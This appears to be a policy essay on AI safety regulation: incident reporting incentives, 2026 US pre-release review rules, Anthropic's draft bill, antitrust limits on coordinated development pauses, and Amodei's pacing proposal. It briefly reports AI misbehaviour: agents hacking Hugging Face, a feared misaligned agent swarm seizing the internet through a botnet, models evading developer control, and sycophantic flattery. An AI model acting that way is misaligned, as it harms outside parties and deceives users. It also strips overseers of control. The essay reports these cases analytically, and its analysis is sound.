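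Buyers would still lack some useful information under Anthropic's plan. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days, but the reports would be exempt from public records laws, so a hospital couldn't use them to find out which developer had fewer incidents. Confidentiality may encourage developers to report more, and it keeps details of vulnerabilities from attackers. But publishing an annual count of incidents for each company would reveal much less than publishing the reports.

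Requiring developers to disclose faults can also discourage them from looking for any. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a serious fault, which a thorough search would find. If the developer has to report the fault, and the report leads to a delay costing $100 million, searching has an expected cost of $20 million. If the developer doesn't search, a fault that exists has a 50 percent chance of being discovered after release, which would cost $150 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The expected cost of not searching is therefore $15 million, so the developer has a financial reason not to search.

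If the developer were allowed to release the model as soon as it fixed the fault, and the delay then cost $50 million, searching would cost an expected $10 million and would be the better choice. An outside evaluator with good access would also remove the incentive not to search, because the evaluator would find the fault before release whether or not the developer had looked for it.

### Who can stop a release

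In June, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether the government should be able to block the release of an AI model. OpenAI proposed that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test the most capable models before release. The Center could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release.

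Khan argues that OpenAI's plan would be weakest when the Center was busiest. The plan would also give a developer little reason to help the testers work quickly, because a late evaluation would be no worse for the developer than an early one and might spare it an embarrassing finding. Khan suggests a limited extension, which would reduce the advantage of delay. OpenAI's approach does prevent a single official from keeping a useful model off the market, and developers would still have to publish the findings and explain their response. Publication could influence a hospital worried about its own patients, but as the example of the two models shows, it does much less to prevent harm to outsiders.

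### The June order and the secret framework

President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The agencies would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary review for such models.

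The government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* notes that the order explicitly disclaims any power to require a license or approval.

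Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on July 1, after officials and company executives settled the matter in "a whirlwind series of phone calls", according to a Politico report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

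After that, a developer had a reason to volunteer for review even if it saw no benefit in being reviewed. Suppose a 30-day wait costs a company $50 million, and refusing review carries a 10 percent chance of a forced withdrawal that would cost $1 billion. The expected cost of refusing is then $100 million, so the company submits its model. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system.

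The White House presented the finished framework to leading AI companies on August 4 but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together some of its contents from press reports and people familiar with it. It appears to cover only closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though one source said neither term was clearly defined. Developers are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. Their employees may have only limited access to it during the review, so a developer could lose research time as well as sales.

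The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On October 30 the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

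### Does secrecy favor the largest labs?

Twenty-eight organizations complained about the secrecy in a letter to Trump on September 9. They included the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute, which seldom agree about regulation. ARI (2026) and the other groups warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source labs, invite regulatory capture and make customers more dependent on the biggest developers' models.

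Akerlof's example shows how this could happen. If customers come to treat government review as a certificate, a reviewed model sells for 20. Buyers can't tell a small lab with an equally safe model but no access to the review from a lab with an unsafe one. The small lab can therefore charge only 10, which doesn't cover its cost of 16. Restricting the certificate to a few companies drives out safe products, even though it would drive out unsafe ones if every company could apply.

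Nobody has yet shown that customers use the review this way, and it isn't designed to measure most of what they care about. For example, a classified test of hacking skills doesn't measure whether a model gives a hospital correct drug doses. Nolan also reports the opposite argument, that leaving open models out of the review helps companies trying to catch up because they face fewer obstacles. Being left out could help or hurt a small developer, depending on whether it loses more from waiting for a review or from not having one.

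The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them, and one that knew the exact threshold could keep a model just below it. Those reasons don't apply to the deadlines, the appeals procedure or how a company asks for a review. The groups that signed the letter accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts.

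### Anthropic's proposals of June and October

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The 37-page bill never mentions the company, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, but an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft. The spokesperson said it "represents the proposals" in the June framework, though the two differ in several important ways.

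| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Above 10²⁵ operations, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Above 10²⁵ operations, with a $500 million revenue test for a second tier |
| Evaluators' qualifications | Published standards; possible licenses and ratings | Registration; evaluators certify themselves |
| Evaluators' pay | Possible government or pooled funding | The developer may pay if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
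| Power to block | Several options, from agency bans to lawsuits | Only a federal court can suspend a model, at first for 45 days |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with an equally strong federal regime | Overrides state rules on safety disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

The draft would require an evaluation every 180 days, but it leaves out most of the protections against lenient evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), expects auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from Obernolte and Trahan, would require evaluators to have licenses.

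Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding it. A lenient evaluator could avoid reporting a risk by calling it serious but not imminent. The developer, which pays the evaluator's fee, would probably welcome that.

To stop a model, the department would have to prove to a federal court in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. None of the hacking incidents that AI companies disclosed over the summer appears to have done that much harm. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the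 advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge would hear about that danger anyway, because the department has to prove it, but the instruction to consider the harm from an order still favors the developer.

In June, Anthropic had listed lawsuits as one way to prevent abuse of the blocking power, so this part of the draft is consistent with the framework, though lawsuits are among the weakest of the options. The draft's treatment of state laws is harder to reconcile with the framework, because Anthropic also said in June that Congress should leave those laws alone unless the federal regime matched or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. The draft has no licensing, no random assignment and, according to Hashim, no way for the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators later.

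The draft would also prevent any other federal agency from suspending a model, which would rule out a repeat of the June action against Anthropic. Hashim sees this as a company protecting itself from a government that had treated it capriciously. That is probably part of it, but the protection would cover Anthropic's competitors too. It might also improve testing, because a developer that fears a sudden and unlimited ban has more reason to avoid looking for faults than one that knows what evidence a court will require. But this benefit depends on a demanding evaluator, which the draft does little to ensure.

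Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said Anthropic's draft AI safety bill did not include everything the company eventually wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that offering lawmakers such a weak starting point was itself a bad sign. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Cimino also called the language on state laws "not precise enough", and the company promised to rewrite it.

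### What buyers choose

Certificates and published tests only work if buyers act on them, and so far there is more evidence that businesses choose AI models for performance and price. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, reported in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that only 11 percent of the companies it surveyed had changed suppliers in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. It found that companies moved to better models even when older ones became much cheaper.

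Price appears to matter more to the companies in a November 2026 report from the Republican chairs of two House committees. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* says the chairs found that American companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customize. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

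These companies may still care about safety. A business that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't have to send its customers' data to the developer, which is a security advantage. A list of well-known adopters doesn't show how common the practice is, but it does suggest that the lack of an American safety review hasn't deterred these companies.

A buyer can also knowingly accept a risk because others will bear most of the harm. The medical software company that skipped clinical tests when it paid for only a fifth of the harm might choose a cheaper, less safe model for the same reason. It could learn more about the harm from published error rates, but it would still pay for only a fifth of it.

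Consumers may also enjoy a model's faults, such as flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people talk to AI models about personal conflicts. Flattering answers left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. Yet participants rated those answers as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

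Similarly, in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it was too flattering. The company later explained that users had liked the update in small trials, although some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off. A developer guided by customer ratings would therefore have chosen the worse product. An outside test for flattery could have caught the problem, but users who like being flattered might ignore the result.

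### How users can be more careful

Users also decide how carefully to use a model. Suppose the medical assistant gives a wrong dose once in 1,000 answers and each mistake does $10,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $10 per answer. Checking an answer takes $4 of a doctor's time and catches 80 percent of mistakes, which prevents $8 of expected harm. A doctor who is liable for all the harm will check, but one liable for only a quarter of it saves $2 by checking and will not.

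A safer model can make this doctor less careful. If the error rate falls to one in 2,500, the expected harm is $4 per answer, and checking prevents only $3.20 of it. Because checking costs $4, even a fully liable doctor now stops doing it. Expected harm to patients rises from the $2 per answer that remained after checking to $4. The total cost of harm and checking falls from $6 to $4, so stopping makes financial sense, but twice as many patients are injured. A hospital that wanted fewer injuries would have to require the check or make it cheaper, for example by having software compare each dose with a drug database.

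If the doctor were liable for everything, the developer would have less reason to improve the model. If the developer were liable for everything, the doctor would have no financial reason to check its output. Courts can avoid both problems by asking whether each party took reasonable care, if the courts can work out what each should have done.

Lawyers provide some evidence of how users behave when they are liable for AI errors. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Judges have since caught hundreds of similar filings, even though lawyers are responsible for what they submit. The penalties may have prevented many more, though nobody knows how many lawyers check their citations because of them. But when the fine is modest and few lawyers expect to receive one, a busy lawyer still has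 a good reason to skip the check.

Developers can also restrict careless use through their terms. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have prohibited tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. These terms change behavior only if the developer enforces them. If a clinic saves $1,000 by breaking the rule and would lose $20,000 if OpenAI closed its account, it is better off obeying only if the chance of getting caught exceeds 5 percent. OpenAI can look for violations on its own servers, but it also earns money from the clinic's use, and the written ban may help OpenAI in court even if the company seldom enforces it. With a downloaded model, the developer usually can't see what the clinic is doing and has no account to close.

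## What competition law allows rivals to agree on

Both labs in the two-lab race would do better if they agreed to take care, but an agreement between competitors to slow down may be illegal.

In the United States, the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would outlaw most contracts, since even a hospital's one-year contract with a software company can shut out that company's rivals for the year. Courts therefore ask whether separate firms made an agreement and, if so, whether it restrained trade unreasonably. A developer that delays a model on its own has made no agreement, so section 1 doesn't apply, even if its rivals later do the same for their own reasons.

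Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means the plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement exists, and the defendants cannot try to justify it. Price-fixing is the best-known example, and agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se too. If two bakeries with 2 percent of a city's bread sales agree to bake fewer loaves, they break the law even if customers notice no effect.

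Courts judge some agreements between rivals under the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition, instead of treating them as automatically illegal. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this test to limits on televised college football because a league needs some shared rules to exist, though it still struck the limits down. AI developers would find it hard to use that argument, since each can build a model without the others.

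Customers who win a Sherman Act case receive three times their loss. Suppose an agreement to take care would gain each lab 15, as in the race, but each would have a 20 percent chance of losing a lawsuit. If each lab's share of the customers' loss is 30, it would owe 90 in tripled damages. The expected cost would be 18, which is more than the gain, so neither lab would sign. With ordinary damages, the expected cost would be 6 and both labs would sign.

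Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that legal uncertainty alone can deter companies from working together, even on projects that a court would probably allow. He notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. But competitors also have commercial reasons not to show each other unreleased products.

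### Why the engineers' safety defense failed

The most important precedent for a safety agreement is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from competing on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public.

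The Supreme Court did not decide whether that was true because it considered the question irrelevant. Congress had already chosen competition as the general policy, so a court could ask only whether an agreement helped or hurt competition, not whether competition was good. The justices called the society's defense a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". An industry that considers itself too dangerous for competition should ask Congress for an exception.

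Labs that agreed to slow down would make much the same argument as the engineers. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) doubts that courts would accept it, though he thinks they might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer, so the two cases differ mainly in scale.

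A safety agreement is more likely to survive a legal challenge if it also helps competition. A shared test that told buyers which models were safe would let developers compete on safety, and this would count in the agreement's favor under the rule of reason. But buyers have little reason to pay for safeguards that protect only outsiders. The legal defense is therefore stronger for dangers that customers already care about than for the ones that most worry advocates of a pause.

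### Four kinds of cooperation, from least to most risky

| Form of cooperation | What each developer still decides alone | Likely legal treatment | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | What to build, when to release it and what to charge | Rule of reason, with an exemption for some cyber threats | Low |
| Common test standards | Whether to release a model after seeing the result | Rule of reason | Low, if the tests are fair |
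| Separate contracts with one auditor | Whether to sign, but not whether to stop after a failed test | Uncertain | High |
| Agreement to pause | Very little while the pause lasts | Possibly illegal per se | Highest |

Sharing threat information is usually legally safe because it doesn't limit what anyone sells. For example, one developer might warn the others that criminals have found a new way around a model's refusals. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted such sharing from the antitrust laws. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers relevant research on AI models, but he wants Congress to say so explicitly. The act is temporary, and Congress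 let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 before renewing it.

Warning a rival about a safety problem carries more antitrust risk when the warning also reveals business plans. For example, a rival's safety team can use the information that a developer's new model helps people attack power grids. If the developer adds that it is delaying the model until March, the rival also learns that it faces less pressure to compete until then. Companies can reduce this risk by sending warnings through a third party that removes dates and prices.

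Common test standards are legal in many industries, but companies have abused them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire safety association's meeting with people who would vote against approving plastic conduit. The association rejected plastic by 394 votes to 390, and the Supreme Court refused to shield the largest of these makers from antitrust liability. The leading AI labs could do something similar by writing a test that open models fail because of how developers distribute them, regardless of how dangerous the models are.

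Whether joint testing is legal also depends on what companies agree to do with the results. *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) concerned a gas industry association that tested heaters and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. A manufacturer alleged that the tests were arbitrary and that gas utilities in the association refused to supply gas for heaters without the seal. The Supreme Court held that this could violate section 1. For AI developers, publishing test scores and letting hospitals choose is legally much safer than agreeing with cloud providers to refuse service to any model that fails.

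### Alaga and Schuett's pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) is the most detailed proposal for a joint pause. Under this proposal, developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once their models meet agreed safety thresholds.

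Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organize pauses in AI development. Each developer could decide for itself whether to pause, under public pressure; the developers could sign a joint agreement; they could all hire the same auditor; or a law could require them to pause. Felstead sees little legal risk in voluntary pauses, because the developers make no agreement. He thinks a court might treat a joint agreement as a plain limit on output, which would be illegal per se.

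The auditor version is more defensible, since each developer signs only its own contract. But one developer's failed test would still stop another's work, and courts have found agreements among rivals who signed separate contracts. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named all eight. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court inferred that they had agreed with each other. AI developers would be in a similar position if each signed only because it knew the others were signing.

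A pause that developers could rely on would need a clear trigger, a duty to notify the others, inspections and a penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these features also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague promise to be careful would be hard to attack in court but would do little to reassure a competitor.

A promise in OpenAI's charter could raise the same problem. OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Felstead thinks stopping competition could be lawful on its own, because a company can do that without anyone else's agreement. Assisting the other project would probably require its consent, and therefore an agreement. The charter's wording is too vague to tell when OpenAI would do either.

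Developers could get some of the benefits of a pause without an agreement. Competitors may lawfully watch each other and respond, as petrol stations do when they copy the price across the road. If a law required every developer to disclose how fast it was increasing its training runs, each could slow down on its own and speed up again if the others sped up. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model sustain pacing in much this way. But firms that cannot talk to each other may still end up racing.

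### More room for public benefits in the EU

The EU's equivalent of section 1 is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. But it lets companies defend an agreement that improves production or promotes technical or economic progress if consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains.

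In 1999 the European Commission used this exception to allow washing machine manufacturers to stop making and importing their least efficient models. It counted the reduction in pollution as well as buyers' lower electricity bills. It also said the environmental benefits would have been enough even if individual buyers had gained nothing, an argument with which the American engineers could not have won.

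The Commission's 2023 guidelines are stricter because they count benefits to society only if the people who receive them overlap substantially with the product's customers. An agreement to prevent an AI catastrophe could probably meet that condition, because subscribers would be among the victims. The developers would have more trouble showing that a joint pause was indispensable, since the Commission could ask why each developer couldn't test more thoroughly on its own or why governments couldn't act instead.

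European law can also be harsh on agreements to hold back technology. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers that agreed on a minimum amount of testing would be in a much better position than the carmakers, provided that each developer remained free to do more.

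Most large developers sell in both the United States and the European Union, so they would need to satisfy both sets of rules. An American exemption wouldn't bind the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

### The disputes of 2026

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, calling them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the FTC and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. By late June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and Felstead reports that several submissions asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. Antitrust experts were still asking for such guidance in mid-November.

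Some members of Congress wanted to go further. In June, Representative Latta of Ohio drafted an antitrust exemption, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, for companies that exchange information about AI security risks in good faith. It also covered companies that coordinate delays to reduce those risks. This second provision was more ambitious because it would have let rivals agree on the timing of their work as well as share warnings.

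Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, sought an antitrust exemption for AI safety through the annual defense bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow version at one stage of the negotiations. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress was still negotiating over the bill in early December, and no such exemption had become law.

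The dispute became much more public on September 12, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they were seeking barriers to protect themselves from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

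On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which would give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

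The complaint relies on public statements rather than leaked emails or secret minutes. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes its claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that Anthropic knew the legal risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company didn't need to wait for an exemption, and its policy chief then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

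A proposal to a competitor can be illegal even if it's made in public. In 2010 the FTC accused the truck rental company U-Haul of inviting its competitor Budget to raise prices, partly through its chairman's remarks on a public earnings call. U-Haul settled without admitting it had broken the law. But courts generally protect companies that ask the government for a law or an exemption, even when the result would hurt competitors. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to such requests, or to any company slowing down on its own.

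The suit faces two obstacles. The plaintiffs must prove an agreement, but several executives can support the same idea without promising each other anything, and the weeks of joint work may have concerned tests or security instead of speed. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, which requires comparing this year's model with one that nobody built, rather than with last year's. If the case survives an early motion to dismiss, though, they could demand the companies' internal messages, which may contain better evidence. The press had reported no ruling by early December.

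White House support would not protect the companies from antitrust law either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of the oil companies' scheme did not give the companies immunity. Unless Congress grants an exemption, the same principle would apply to any coordination under the industry accord reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, September 29, 2026).

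### The case for an exemption, and the case against

An exemption has the advantage that it can stop private lawsuits. Felstead suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act already requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of a project pay only ordinary damages if they lose. In the example at the start of this section, that change was enough to make both labs sign. But the act excludes agreements that limit output, so it doesn't cover a pause. Felstead would allow such limits if companies could show that the limits reduced a specific risk, through a process that was transparent, temporary and open to review.

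Ferguson's suspicion has a sound economic basis. Suppose the leading model earns its developer $500 million a month, but would earn it $200 million a month once rivals released better ones. If those rivals delayed their releases by three months, the leader would earn an extra $900 million. It would therefore have a good reason to propose a joint pause even if it saw no danger, and its customers would wait longer for better models. The gain would be smaller if developers outside the agreement kept releasing theirs.

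The effect of an exemption therefore depends largely on what it covers. Amodei described a waiver for conversations. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described requests to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption permitting a coordinated slowdown. An exemption for sharing test results wouldn't let the leader in the example collect its $900 million, but one that covered release dates could, unless an independent evaluator decided when a pause began and ended.

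Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for immunity "a ruse", but they also discuss how to structure safety talks in the meantime, so they object to the immunity more than to the talks. Altman's statement that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption supports their case, at least for ordinary safety work. The *Buist* suit is evidence against it, since it shows that companies can face a claim for triple damages within a week of discussing a slower pace, though it doesn't show that they would lose.

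### Guidance from the agencies

Most of the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, but saw value in guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, published a selection of the panel's anonymous answers in November without saying how many people held each view, so the survey is better evidence of the arguments than of how common they are.

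Some respondents thought existing law was enough. One suggested that a standard-setting organization could deal with safety concerns without any change in the law, but accepted that fear of lawsuits might discourage some useful cooperation. Existing law does seem to be enough for shared tests and threat warnings, which courts already judge under the rule of reason. But this doesn't change the legal position of an agreement between rivals to pause development.

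Others wanted the agencies to answer specific questions. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. One respondent asked for "prompt (!)" replies, which the agencies have promised before. In spring 2020 they said they would answer questions about pandemic projects within seven days. Guidance is also easier to correct than a statute if AI changes.

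The main weakness of agency guidance is that it binds few people. A favorable letter would not have prevented the *Buist* plaintiffs from suing, and state attorneys general can bring their own cases. An agency also cannot overrule *Professional Engineers*. One respondent warned that officials who weighed safety against lost competition might be doing what that decision forbids, and that other social goals would soon follow as excuses. The respondent still preferred guidance to an exemption from Congress.

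Guidance would therefore help most with cooperation that is probably already legal. If companies avoid testing each other's unreleased models only because their lawyers are unsure of the rules, a clear letter could persuade them to start. Guidance would help much less with a joint pause, because the lawyers have good reason to worry about one.

### A statute that orders the pause

Congress could also make the agreement unnecessary by passing a law. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution, because a developer that stops work when a statute requires it isn't conspiring with anyone. Such a law corresponds to the legal requirement in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. The Supreme Court advised the engineers to ask Congress for different rules, and AI developers could lobby for this law together.

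One of the Chamber's respondents favored regulating AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had already proven they lack the incentive to keep their models safe. A statute gives companies less freedom than an exemption does to design a pause that suits them. But Congress has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and who measures them, and Felstead doesn't expect it to do so soon.

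States could act first. Since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Sherman Act has not applied to restraints that a state itself imposes, so California could in principle order developers to stop after a failed test. A state law that merely allowed the companies to agree among themselves would protect them only if state officials actively supervised the result.

Any such protection covers only what the law requires. If a statute ordered a three-month pause and the developers agreed to extend it to six, competition law would still treat the extra three months as an agreement between competitors.

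## Voluntary restraint compared with a rule that binds every developer

A developer that slows down on its own breaks no competition law, but it may lose heavily. In the two-lab race, a lab that took care while its rival rushed had an expected payoff about half of what it would have had by rushing too. A company that promises to slow down accepts this kind of loss for as long as it keeps the promise.

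Rivals also can't easily check whether a company is keeping its word, because they don't see its training runs or how it uses models internally. Arbel says OpenAI gave its safety team far less computing power than it had promised. If that is true, outsiders had no way to measure the shortfall. Even a competitor that discovers a broken promise usually has no contract to enforce.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they didn't ask their employers to slow down.

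### What makes cooperation more likely

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, names five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. A developer is more willing to take care if it trusts its rivals to do the same and if it gains more when everyone takes care. It is also more willing if it would lose less by taking care while a rival rushes, if it would gain less by rushing while a rival takes care, and if the result would be worse when everyone rushes.

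The second version of the two-lab race, in which each lab does best by copying the other, shows how these conditions interact. There, a lab expected 50 if both took care, 12 if only it did, 48 if only it rushed and 20 if both rushed. Taking care was its better choice only if it was more than 80 percent sure that its rival would too. Changing any one of the four payoffs by 4 lowers the trust it needs:

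| Change | Trust needed for care to be the better choice |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Mutual care is worth 54 instead of 50 | 57% |
| A careful lab with a rushing rival expects 16 instead of 12 | 67% |
| A lab that rushes alone expects 44 instead of 48 | 57% |
| Both labs expect 16 instead of 20 if both rush | 67% |

In the original version, no amount of trust was enough without a penalty. Companies acting alone can build trust, for example by letting outsiders inspect their work, more easily than they can change the payoffs.

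### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the pace at which they improve AI's capabilities. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

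He didn't want to stop training models. He wanted companies to have time to make them safe, and thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models.
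2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, embedding evaluators, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors. He considered the evaluators the key to verifying any later promise to slow down, though their presence doesn't itself slow a company. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

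For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. A substantial limit on all AI development would be the most difficult. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

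### How the other labs responded

Within nine hours, the leaders of three rival labs had endorsed the general idea. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, who would need fewer of them if they slowed down.

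Altman went further than the others by saying that OpenAI would also bring in embedded evaluators. He accepted that safety work would slow progress and said the delay would be worth it. He had also just said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That decision is better evidence of restraint than a post on X because it might cost the company money, though a company can have several reasons for delaying a share sale.

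None of these replies included a number, such as a limit on computing power or a minimum time between models. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season manipulation. He ignored that a company might sincerely want a common rule but lose too much by acting alone, as in the two-lab race.

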